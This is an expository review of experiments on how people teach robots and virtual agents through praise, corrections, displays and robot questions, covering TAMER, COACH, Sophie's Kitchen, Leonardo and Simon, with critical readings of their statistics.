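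### Training virtual dogs

Policy shaping treats praise as a message, while ordinary reinforcement learning treats it as an incentive. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed a task to distinguish these two readings. A virtual dog starts in one corner of a nine-tile yard and must reach a house in the opposite corner. A path runs along two edges of the yard, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog must avoid.

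In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues used these answers to account for how much reward each person thought would offset a punishment when checking whether that person's feedback would reward a dog overall for walking in a loop. For 36 of the 39 people, it would. One such loop, up the path, through the garden and back to the start, earned an average of 1.2 on a scale where a few treats are worth 1.

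The scale mixed physical rewards with words, and people may use a biscuit as an incentive but "good dog" as a message. In a second version, 40 people could choose only physical responses and another 40 only verbal ones. Thirty-six of the first group and 35 of the second created loops.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people set up incentives, but only part of the feedback fits the alternative Ho and colleagues had in mind. Fifteen people praised right steps and criticised wrong ones, which fits policy shaping. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. A policy-shaping learner would interpret that praise as evidence that the dog should go backwards. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later.

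They then had 180 people teach dogs that really learned. Each person taught one of six learners for ten simulated days. Four collected reward in different ways, and the other two used Bayes' rule to infer which policy the teacher had in mind.

People taught all six learners to stay on the path, but only the two that made inferences learned to go into the house reliably. The others learned to keep earning praise outside. Computer simulations showed that a teacher could have trained all six by rewarding the final step and punishing any step backwards or into the garden. People did not find this strategy in ten days, and they did not praise intermediate steps any less when the dog was exploiting that praise. Learners that used the rewards to plan ahead were better at collecting them than those that learned by habit, but harder to teach. The main result held in two further experiments with 180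 people each, one with dogs that made no random moves and another with preschool children in place of dogs.

People may expect a learner to interpret their feedback because other people do. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Praise relative to what the learner usually does

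TAMER and policy shaping both assume that an action deserves the same response however well the learner is doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. People watched the dog walk to a goal three times. On the first two walks, some saw a bad dog that cut through forbidden tiles, some saw an "alright" dog that took a legal but roundabout route, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route, so everyone judged the same first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response was +9.8 after the bad dog, −18.3 after the alright dog and −10.8 after the good dog.

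Teachers therefore praised or criticised the same step depending on what had come before. Any system that fits one fixed score to each behaviour learns from feedback whose meaning changes as the learner improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 and the learner nearly always takes the worst, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 and earns praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the best, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and earns criticism. When the learner always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero and the teacher can stop commenting.

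Their algorithm, COACH, applies such feedback directly to the policy:

1. The learner picks an action according to its current policy π, which depends on adjustable parameters θ.
2. It receives feedback f and matches it to an action it took a moment earlier.
3. It updates the parameters: θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

The fraction gives the direction to change θ to make the action more probable. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, criticism moves them in the opposite direction, and stronger feedback moves them further. The learner never predicts what the teacher will say. If the teacher has said nothing, f is zero and the policy stays the same.

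The dog experiment only partly supports this reading. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet people gave it the most negative feedback on average. Perhaps they were annoyed that their earlier feedback had changed nothing. Ho and colleagues also found a mismatch when 41 people trained a dog programmed to improve. Praise for correct steps on the path declined over the days, as the advantage would, but after seven perfect days it still averaged about 0.43 out of 1. People seem to judge partly by a fixed standard and partly by comparison with what they have come to expect.

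A comparison also requires the teacher to know how the learner usually behaves, which she can only estimate by watching it. In the small yard, people's ratings of the improving dog's ability followed its true ability closely (average correlation 0.93), but their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were much less accurate (0.49). If a robot's errors are rare or hard to see, its teacher may be comparing its latest action with a policy it no longer follows.

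MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. One trainer taught it five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. Two of the behaviours were composed of simpler parts. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and rewarded the whole sequence so that it would go to the cylinder without the ball. The robot learned the three simple behaviours with TAMER but failed at the two composed ones.

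TAMER had trouble because it treats the size of each response as a target. MacGlashan and colleagues rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. If the rapid rewards had added up to 5 for staying and 3 for driving, the later +1 would have set TAMER's target for staying at only 1, below the 3 for driving. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

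COACH might do less well with an ordinary user than it did in this comparison, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed for, such as tapering off praise. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback states a reward, labels the right action or gives the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for all three types of feedback.

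Habits may also be hard to correct. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) predicts that feedback scaled by the policy's gradient will have less effect once the learner is nearly certain of what to do. In a standard policy of this kind, the update for an action is proportional to 1 − π(s, a), so criticism of something the robot does 99% of the time has one-fiftieth of the effect it would have on something the robot does half the time. On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the preference for each action directly.

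### Silence, delay and tired teachers

The dog experiments required a response after each step, and the dog waited for it, but real teachers sometimes say nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learner records silence as a reward of zero, which ranks below faint praise and above mild criticism. TAMER can either ignore silence or count it as zero. Knox and Stone updated the model only when feedback arrived in their experiment with the 19 models, but at every step in the one with 42 people. Policy shaping normally leaves its count unchanged when the teacher is silent.

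Silence can be informative, however. If a teacher praises 90% of right actions but criticises only 30% of wrong ones, she is silent after 10% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, so her silence is seven times as likely after a mistake. For a teacher with the opposite habit, silence suggests approval. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, tried several interpretations of silence and several instructions to teachers, and found that both affected how useful the feedback was. Their teachers were willing to comment often, but were still silent 30% of the time on average. Another method, SABL, estimates how often a given teacher praises and criticises to infer what her silence probably means.

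Delayed feedback is a problem mostly for robots that make decisions quickly. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and in that time the TurtleBot made six to 24 decisions. TAMER spread each response over this whole interval. COACH matched each response to the decision six steps back, near the short end of the range, and used a fading record to give earlier decisions some of the credit. Griffith and colleagues left the problem to future work, so the formula for policy shaping assumes that the learner knows which action a comment is about.

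Teachers also comment less as a session goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue or a response to the learner's improvement, and the two can't be told apart by the amount of feedback alone. COACH and policy shaping can tolerate the drop because they keep what they have learned when the teacher stops commenting. But a version of TAMER that counts silence as zero gradually lowers its prediction for actions the teacher has stopped praising, until its prediction for some other action is higher.

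### Faces, voices and time spent nearby

A robot can tell from a key press whether its teacher is pleased, but it has to infer this from a facial expression or a remark. In either case, it must still work out what her approval means. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies facial expressions within TAMER, treating them as judgements of the learner's behaviour. This approach keeps TAMER's assumptions and adds the risk of misreading the face, since a person may well smile at a robot because it has done something silly.

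In 2010, Ana Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a robot by voice, using spoken comments to adjust its reward. According to Knox and Stone, the discount factor was 0.9, which is high enough for the robot in the table example to start pacing. But the voice-trained robot also received a reward from the task itself, and a suitable task reward can make pacing yield less reward than other behavior.

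Habibian and colleagues describe a third case, in which a robot in a public place used the time people spent near it as its reward and learned to engage them more. Time makes more sense as a reward than praise does, because the designers wanted people to stay longer. But people also linger near a robot that is confusing or in their way, and a robot that only measures time cannot distinguish these visitors from those enjoying themselves.

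## Experiments with robots that show what they have learned

A teacher who judges a robot against its usual behaviour can learn what is usual by watching it, but this is slow. Thomaz therefore had the learner in Sophie's Kitchen show what it was considering before it acted.

### Sophie looks before acting

In the guidance version of the game, Sophie paused before each action so that the player could click on an object. In the gaze version, Sophie uses this pause to find the action with the highest value in its table and any others with values close to it. It then looks for one second at the object that each of these actions involves. If picking up the bowl has a much higher value than any other action, Sophie looks at the bowl and picks it up. If actions involving the bowl, the tray and the flour have similar values, it looks at all three, so the player sees the candidates but also waits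 longer. As Sophie learns, fewer actions have values close to the highest, so it speeds up.

Thomaz put both versions on the web and compared when players gave guidance. (The statistics imply 53 players.) Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from. Thomaz counted Sophie as uncertain when three or more actions had similar values and as fairly sure when three or fewer did. Players who could see Sophie's gaze gave 48% of their guidance when it was uncertain and 79% when it was fairly sure, compared with 36% and 85% for players who could not.

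These percentages add up to more than 100 because moments with exactly three choices count in both categories. Subtraction separates them:

| Actions Sophie was considering | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

The shift towards uncertain moments is still there, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so give half the p-value of a two-tailed test. Doubling the values gives p = 0.03 for when Sophie was fairly sure and p = 0.054 for when it was uncertain, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

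Gaze may also be only part of the explanation. In the gaze version, Sophie paused longer when it was more uncertain, while in the other version the pause was always the same length. Players may therefore have given more guidance at uncertain moments partly because they had more time to click. The comparison also covers only when players gave guidance, so it does not show whether Sophie learned to bake the cake sooner.

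### Leonardo and the three buttons

A second experiment, with the humanoid robot Leonardo, measured how long a whole task took. Participants stood facing Leonardo with a red, a green and a blue button between them. They taught it the buttons' names by pointing and speaking, checked that it had learned them, had it switch all three on, and told it that the task was done. The cameras sometimes missed a gesture and the speech recogniser sometimes misheard, so Leonardo could attach a name to the wrong button. If nobody noticed, the mistake caused trouble when the person later asked for that button.

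With nine of the participants, Leonardo looked at the button they pointed to, followed their heads with its eyes, and shrugged with a questioning expression when it failed to understand. With another nine, it looked straight ahead except just before pressing or pointing to a button, and nodded or shook its head only in answer to a direct question. (Thomaz recruited 21 people but discarded three recordings. The robot malfunctioned in two, and in the third the participant lost track of the task and spent a long time playing with the robot.)

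The table gives average times, with the number of sessions in brackets. The numbers for the two lower rows follow from the averages.

| Sessions | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 105 seconds (9) | 176 seconds (9) |
| With no error or one | 90 seconds (3) | 82 seconds (5) |
| With two or more errors | 112 seconds (6) | 293 seconds (4) |

The overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The difference in sessions with two or more errors looks much stronger (p = 0.008), but splitting the sessions by number of errors undermines the comparison. Thomaz expected the signals to help people contain errors, so the number of errors is itself a result, and groups sorted by it may differ in more than what Leonardo showed. One of the four sessions without signals in the bottom row had 11 errors, while no session with signals had more than six. Some of the extra time may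 therefore have gone on fixing more errors, rather than on fixing each one more slowly. A fairer test would have planted the same errors in both groups and timed the repairs.

Another measure avoids this problem because it uses all 18 sessions. People asked Leonardo to point to a named button 1.4 times on average when it gave signals and 6.9 times when it did not (p = 0.015). The videos suggest that they asked less often when it gave signals because they took its gaze as confirmation that it had understood which button they meant. If someone wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo looking at the red one, they would quickly point to the red one and name it instead.

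In sessions with at most one error, the signals seem to have slowed people down. Naming the buttons took 41 seconds with signals and 25 without, apparently because people waited for Leonardo to look before they moved on. The experiment also cannot show which signal helped, because each session included either all of the gaze, shrugs and unprompted nods or none of them.

### Expressions of emotion

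Another version of Leonardo, which explored on its own, showed how its learning was going through a face with more than 20 moving parts. Thomaz first had the face continuously show how aroused and how pleased the robot was meant to be. This kept it close to an average expression nearly all the time, so she switched to stronger expressions that lasted two or three seconds. Leonardo looked surprised when something new happened and it began to form a task around the event. When it tried a task it already knew, it looked as if it was concentrating, then looked happy or sad depending on the result.

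Leonardo used the same happy face to acknowledge praise and, with a nod, to acknowledge a name for a task. A teacher who has just praised Leonardo for finishing a task cannot tell whether its smile means that it met its own goal or only that it heard her. The button experiment tested only one of these expressions, the look of confusion.

Broekens and Chetouani have argued that a robot's emotional expressions should come directly from its learning algorithm. The robot could show joy when the bracketed term in the Q-learning update is positive, meaning a step turned out better than predicted, and distress when it is negative, meaning the step turned out worse. Each expression would then have an exact meaning, but the teacher would learn only that the robot's estimate had changed, not what the estimate was. The term shrinks as predictions improve, so a robot that had finished learning to maximise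 the wrong reward would look as calm as one that had learned to maximise the right one.

### Displays that a teacher can see or feel

Lights, touch and augmented reality can show more of what a robot arm has learned than a face could. Habibian and colleagues describe several examples. Tang and colleagues (2019) wrapped an arm in LED lights that show its status and what it is about to do. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) put inflatable displays around the joints. When the robot is unsure how to move a joint, the display there inflates, so a teacher guiding the arm by hand can feel which joint needs help. Mullen and colleagues (2021) overlaid augmented reality graphics on the teacher's view of the room to show what the robot had learned, and used a wristband that vibrated whenever the robot was unsure of its next action.

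People may like a display without understanding the robot any better. As Habibian and colleagues recount, Diehl and colleagues (2020) showed people simulated movements and asked which were wrong. People preferred augmented reality to an ordinary screen but made errors at the same rate with both. More detail does not necessarily help. Struckmeier and colleagues (2019) found that people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused spoken explanations than after longer ones.

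Habibian and colleagues followed their review with a case study in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a small chair. The participants were 21 to 35 years old, and eight had interacted with a robot before. The arm had to pick up wooden legs and insert them into a base. The researchers had trained it on a few expert examples, which were not enough for the whole task. Participants could stop the arm at any time and move it to where it should have gone. The robot added each correction to its examples and retrained its policy to match them.

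To decide what to display, the robot used a method with four steps:

1. It trained several copies of its policy on the same examples, each from a different random starting point.
2. At each stage of the task, every copy proposed a waypoint, which is the next position for the arm to reach.
3. The robot took the average of these proposals as the waypoint it had learned.
4. If the proposals varied by more than a set amount, the robot marked that waypoint as uncertain.

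Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, and the robot restarted from the same incomplete training each time. The order varied, with four people starting on each condition. In one, the only feedback was the arm's movements. In another, a computer screen showed a simulated arm, with a sphere at each learned waypoint that was green if the robot was confident and red if it was not. In the third, a headset displayed the markers in the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the person's wrist as the arm approached an uncertain waypoint.

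When people could see only the arm's movements, they misread which leg the robot was going for 35% of the time. In one case the robot was reaching for the leftmost leg and the participant mistakenly corrected it towards the rightmost, which taught it about a step it was not attempting. With either display, people identified the right leg every time, partly because the markers showed them where the arm was going next. After teaching, the robot also made smaller errors in locating the chair parts with the screen than with movement alone, and smaller errors still with the headset and wristband. Both differences were statistically significant.

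The robot learned best with the headset and wristband, but participants' trust did not follow the same order. Habibian and colleagues measured trust with two questionnaire statements, such as "I could trust the robot to do the task correctly". Participants trusted the robot significantly more with the screen than with movement alone. Average trust was also higher with the headset and wristband than with movement alone, but the difference was not significant. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a real gain. Participants liked the screen most overall, and several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable. A designer who relied on the questionnaires would have chosen the screen, although it produced a less accurate robot than the headset and wristband.

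The case study is the best evidence here that showing what a robot has learned improves the teaching as well as the teacher's confidence, because it measured the robot's learning. But it does not separate the effect of the headset from that of the wristband, or test what happens when the display is wrong. The display can be wrong when copies of a policy trained on the same examples all make the same mistake, because the robot would then mark the mistake in green.

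### Feedback on the teaching itself

These displays leave the teacher to work out what to do differently. According to Habibian and colleagues, experiments by Sena and Howard (2020) indicate that telling people when, where and how to give demonstrations makes their teaching more focused and less mentally demanding.

A robot can also give feedback based on the teacher's habits. When a self-driving car makes a wrong turn, one person may correct it by turning the wheel too far the other way, while another may turn it too little. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) describes MIND MELD, a system that learns such habits and adjusts each person's corrections before the robot learns from them. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) describes a later version in which the robot also instructs the teacher, with the aim of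 improving her demonstrations.

MIND MELD first needs people to do calibration tasks for which the designers already know the right answer, and it assumes that each task has a single best solution. That assumption is reasonable if everyone wants the car to take the shortest route. But if one person prefers to leave extra room around parked cars, the system could treat her preference as poor driving. Changing her corrections without telling her would hide the disagreement, while advising her to drive differently would at least give her a chance to object.

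Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, avoid assuming what the teacher wants by asking her. In their experiment, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle on a three-by-three grid. A teacher chooses three tokens that differ in colour, shape or size, and writes what she wants the robot to learn from them. A large language model matches her description to a list of concepts the robot can learn, such as "unique colours". The robot then computes a mismatch score:

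mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

If the teacher wants to show different colours and picks a blue, a red and a yellow token, the robot learns "unique colours" and the mismatch is 0. If she wants the robot to recognise large tokens but shows it three small ones, the mismatch is 1. The robot averages the mismatch over all her attempts and bases its feedback on that average.

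The formula does not quite fit one of Richter and colleagues' examples. A teacher intends to show different shapes and colours, but two of her three tokens are circles, so the robot learns only "unique colours". The paper gives the mismatch as 0.5, which is the result of dividing by the number of intended concepts. The formula divides by the number of learned concepts, which gives 0. The choice matters because a teacher given a mismatch of 0 would be told that the lesson had succeeded when the robot had missed one of the two concepts.

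Richter and colleagues report that feedback on intentions worked significantly better than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback. They conclude that it improved the teaching and helped people understand how the robot learned. A failed test shows the teacher only that something went wrong, but comparing what the robot learned with what she said she intended to teach can show her which part of the lesson failed to get across. Giving this feedback was unusually easy for this robot because it learned from a fixed list of concepts and could state exactly which ones it had acquired. A robot arm that learns from movements has no such list unless someone builds one.

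Robots can also explain their estimate of what the user values so that the user can correct it, as in work by Yuan and colleagues (2022). A teacher who had gone around the laptop only to avoid a chair could say so at once, but she can correct only the parts of the estimate that the robot explains.

### Examples that reveal a reward function

A robot can also show what it has learned by demonstrating its behavior in revealing situations. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied a simulated self-driving car whose reward function balances distance from other cars against goals such as smooth driving. On an empty road, cautious and aggressive cars drive much the same. If another car is in the way when they need to change lanes, the aggressive one speeds up and cuts in front, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind.

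Huang and colleagues turned inverse reinforcement learning around. The car predicts what a passenger would infer about its reward function from watching it, then searches 21,216 traffic situations for those that would lead her to the right answer. It chooses the set of situations that maximises

P(true reward function | the car's behaviour in those situations)

The choice depends on how well passengers reason. A passenger who reasoned perfectly would rule out any reward function for which the path she saw was not exactly the best. In some situations every other reward function leads to a slightly different path, so a single example would be enough for her. Real passengers cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five other models of the passenger. In the most successful model, the passenger rules out a reward function only if its best path would be visibly far from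 the one she saw.

The researchers tested the models on 161 people, who watched the chosen examples and then tried to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. People who saw the examples from the best of the five models did better than those who saw the example chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). This p-value overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose the best model after seeing the results. The same examples were not clearly better than eight situations chosen at random (p = 0.23), and across all the conditions, people's scores were unrelated to the number of examples they saw.

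People's predictions did depend on whether they had seen both ways of handling a type of situation. Those who saw only one, such as merging in front, were worse at predicting the other than people who had seen no merging. They apparently concluded that the car always merged in front. An accurate demonstration can therefore make a person worse at predicting what the robot will do. Huang and colleagues then added examples to cover each type of manoeuvre. Combined with their best model, this did beat a random selection, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

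A more detailed model of the viewer can have mixed effects on learning. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose demonstrations by considering what people already believed and what else they might have expected the robot to do. People then did better on difficult tests of what they had learned, but worse on easy ones.

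A robot can guard against such failures by checking what people have understood. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses the example of a delivery robot that must weigh crossing mud against taking a longer route. The robot gives a demonstration, tests the person and gives feedback on the answers, so it can correct a misunderstanding during the lesson, which a fixed set of examples cannot do.

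### Critical situations and too much trust

People also need to know when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing them only the situations in which the robot's choice of action matters a great deal. A state s is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and the average are over all the available actions, and t is a threshold that the designer sets. If a robot carrying a cup across an empty stretch of table has three moves worth 10, 9 and 8, the best is only 1 above the average. Next to the laptop, the same moves might be worth 10, 1 and 1, which puts the best 6 above the average. With a threshold of 3, the robot would show its teacher only what it does next to the laptop.

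These values are the robot's own estimates, so the selection shows what it rates as important. Suppose a self-driving car shows that it stops for red lights and for people on crossings. A passenger might be ready to take over when someone crosses elsewhere, but only if she notices that the car has not shown what it does in that case.

Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice faults in what a robot shows them. They showed 72 participants sets of critical situations from the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Each set had at most one fault. When a set showed the robot moving the paddle the wrong way, participants trusted it much less. When a set left out a critical situation, they said they trusted the robot about as much as when nothing was missing. They were somewhat more inclined to take control, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). People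 may therefore trust a robot too much if it shows them only what it recognises as important.

In a second experiment, 60 people judged two driving policies that had learned in simulation, one with less than a third of the other's training. The less trained policy crashed only slightly more often overall, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. One group saw ten critical situations for each policy, another saw each policy drive for a minute, and a third saw how each behaved in random situations. Everyone then rated how likely they were to take control in new situations.

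Only the people who had seen critical situations were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), which is evidence that seeing these situations helped them tell the policies apart. But across the seven critical situations in the test, they were also less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy. This extra trust may have been justified for the better policy, but the worse one fails in two of the seven situations. People trusted the worse policy more than they would have without the display, even though they could distinguish it from the better one.

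Huang and colleagues present the overall rise in trust as a benefit, along with the better discrimination between policies. Whether more trust is a benefit depends on how often people would fail to step in when they should, which ratings of still situations on a screen cannot determine. Cakmak's instructed teachers became confident and tested Simon less, which suggests that too much trust is also a concern while people are still teaching a robot. A teacher who has seen the robot handle ten important situations well may stop looking for others.

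## Experiments with robots that ask their teacher questions

A display can show a teacher what a robot has learned, but it leaves her to work out which example the robot needs next. In active learning, a robot finds the gaps in its own knowledge and asks her for that example. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) note in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* that this method had already reduced the number of labelled examples a learner needs, but that in most tests a program had answered the questions. A program answers every question and never gets bored, so Thomaz's group, by then at Georgia Tech, wanted to see what happens when a robot questions a person. They also hoped that questions would make the robot more transparent.

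### How Simon chose its questions

The group used Simon, the humanoid robot that people had taught to recognise a "house". The teacher places two paper shapes in front of Simon, one above the other, and says whether the pair is an example of the concept. Four colours, three outlines and two sizes make 24 shapes and 552 possible pairs. Simon chooses its questions by a method called query by committee:

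1. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. These hypotheses are the committee.
2. For each object it could ask about, every hypothesis votes +1 (the object belongs to the concept) or −1 (it doesn't).
3. Simon asks about an object whose average vote is as close to zero as possible, because the committee disagrees most about it.
4. The teacher's answer eliminates the hypotheses that voted the wrong way.

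In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz show how the committee shrinks in a simpler case, where the concept is "red" and single objects differ only in colour, shape and size.

| Example | Teacher's label | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | Yes | Seven: red, small, circle, small and red, red circle, small circle, small red circle |
| Small green circle | No | Four: red, small and red, red circle, small red circle |
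| Large red circle | Yes | Two: red, red circle |
| Small red square | Yes | One: red |

After the first example, the small green circle is a good question. Three hypotheses ("small", "circle" and "small circle") include it and four exclude it, so Simon can discard at least three whatever the teacher says. A large green square would be a wasted question, because all seven hypotheses exclude it. If the teacher says no to the small green circle, the large red circle splits the remaining four hypotheses evenly, and the small red square then splits the last two.

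Simon keeps the hypotheses that fit the most examples, so one wrong label need not permanently rule out the right answer. To keep its requests simple, Simon can ask the teacher to replace only one of the two shapes at a time. If both shapes need to change, it has to make two requests. The pair formed after the first request may teach it nothing, and teachers noticed this.

### A pilot study with gestures

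In the first study, a pilot with nine people in 2010, Simon could not yet speak. It pointed at the shape it was asking the teacher to replace, looked towards the group of shapes with the right outline and size, and lit its ears in the requested colour. If it pointed at the lower shape, looked at the small circles and lit its ears red, it meant "Can we put the small red circle here?" Chao and colleagues told people that the robot might try to communicate, but did not describe the gestures.

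Only two of the seven people who saw these gestures worked out that Simon was requesting particular shapes. The other five understood that it needed more examples but not which ones. Some people thought it was pointing out an important shape, or that its ears turned red when it was angry. Two other people taught a version of Simon that made no requests.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | Average time |
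|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the gestures | 2 | 93.75% | 20.3 minutes |
| Saw no gestures | 2 | 79.52% | 24.6 minutes |
| Misread the gestures | 5 | 70.76% | 31.9 minutes |

The five who misread the gestures taught less efficiently than the two who saw none. About 30% of their examples taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% for the other two. Chao and colleagues suggest that the two who saw no gestures took charge and worked through the features systematically, while the five felt that Simon was keeping track for them.

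Groups of two, two and five people can't establish any of this, and the paper acknowledges that none of its results are statistically significant. The researchers also divided the people who saw gestures by whether they understood them, so the two who did may simply have been better teachers. Even the accuracy of the group without gestures is uncertain. The paper's table gives 79.52%, but its text gives 70.76% as the average for this group and the group that misread the gestures. Dividing accuracy by time puts the people without gestures ahead with either figure, at 3.2 or 2.9 percentage points per minute against 2.2. (The paper's own efficiency scores are several times higher than this division gives.)

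In the interviews, the two people who understood Simon's gestures still had doubts about relying on its requests, a problem that better gestures would not solve. One followed all of the requests and taught Simon all four concepts perfectly, but became "skeptical" when it stopped asking and added examples of his own just in case. The other thought the requests were inefficient and sometimes wanted to "disobey". By contrast, the two people without gestures wished that Simon could ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

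### Four ways to run a lesson

By the time of the full study, Simon could speak, and asked questions such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Cakmak and colleagues had 24 people teach it in four sessions each:

- **No questions:** the teacher chose every example.
- **A question every turn:** Simon asked after each example the teacher labelled.
- **Questions under set conditions:** Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of the possible pairs would teach it nothing.
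- **Questions on request:** Simon asked only when the teacher said "Do you have any questions?"

Teachers could ignore the questions. In all three sessions with questions, Simon became significantly more accurate and needed fewer examples to reach the exact rule than in the session without them. Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact rule. The three ways of asking did not differ significantly.

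Everyone taught without questions first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. People also taught a different concept in each session, and they disagreed about which concepts were hard. An experimenter manually entered what people said and checked what Simon's camera saw, so the results do not include the mistakes a robot would make by mishearing an answer.

Questions did not significantly shorten the lessons. People kept teaching after Simon had learned the rule because they had no signal that it had finished. They underestimated Simon's accuracy in the sessions with questions and overestimated it in the session without them. Overestimating is worse because it leads teachers to stop too soon.

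People thought Simon was more intelligent when it asked questions, and enjoyed teaching it more. They disagreed about how often it should ask. One person found a question every turn "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or left out. A teacher who doesn't have to think may stop keeping track of what the robot knows. When people had to choose whether Simon should ask questions on request or under set conditions, two-thirds chose on request because they wanted control over the lesson. The other third preferred to let Simon decide, which took less effort.

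People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked one every turn, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked fewer. This was probably partly because Simon could ask for only one new shape at a time. When it waited before asking, there were few pairs left that it could learn from, so it more often had to ask about a useless pair on the way to a useful one. Most of the questions that people declined in the session with set conditions were about useless pairs. Some people tested Simon on the pair it had asked about and found that it already knew the answer. Cakmak and colleagues also suggest that a teacher who has led the lesson from the start has a plan and may be reluctant to drop it for a question that doesn't fit.

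### Asking about an action, a demonstration or a feature

A robot learning a movement has more kinds of question to choose from. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three, which Georgia Tech (2012) illustrated in a press release with the task of pouring salt:

- A **label query** asks the teacher to judge something the robot does: "Can I pour salt like this?"
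- A **demonstration query** asks her to perform the task from a situation the robot has chosen: "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?"
- A **feature query** asks about one aspect of the task in general: "Can I pour salt from any height?"

A yes to a label query gives the robot another good example, but a no doesn't tell it which part of the movement was wrong, and it may already have spilled the salt. In a demonstration query, the robot chooses the starting position and leaves the rest to the teacher. The answer to a feature query can apply to many movements at once, but the robot needs a way to refer to the feature. It may represent a tilt as a rotation of its hand about some axis, which would mean little to most people, but it can tilt the bottle as it asks.

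Cakmak and Thomaz studied which questions people ask as learners by having 12 people learn four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to represent a sandwich. For each task, people watched videos of two demonstrations, asked at least three questions and then tried the task themselves. Each person asked an average of 40.58 questions over the session. They asked about features in 82% of these questions, for a judgement in 14% and for a demonstration in 4%. They phrased 81% of their questions as yes-or-no questions. They accompanied 59% of their feature questions with an action or gesture, such as gripping a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered.

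The setup probably favoured feature questions. People could replay the two demonstrations whenever they liked, so they had less reason to ask for a third. Feature questions were also a broad category, which included any general question about an aspect of the task.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. They demonstrated each skill twice by moving Simon's arm, then answered two questions about it. Simon asked only label queries about the cereal, only demonstration queries about the salt and only feature queries about the drink. At the end, the teachers said which type of query was smartest and which was easiest to answer.

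| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average time for Simon to ask | 14.1 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Average time for the person to answer | 3.3 seconds | 24.1 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The ranking for smartness is statistically significant, but the rankings for ease and for how much the question would help the robot are not. Georgia Tech's press release describes feature queries as the type people preferred, which goes beyond the evidence. Feature queries were also the hardest to understand. Five people needed help with at least one, and excluding those cases, the average answer took about four seconds.

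Yes-or-no questions are quick, but the answers can leave out something the robot needs to know. One participant answered yes to a question from the robot Simon, then wrote in the questionnaire that the movement "would only work for a full box of cereal". People may not mention such conditions because they doubt a robot would understand.

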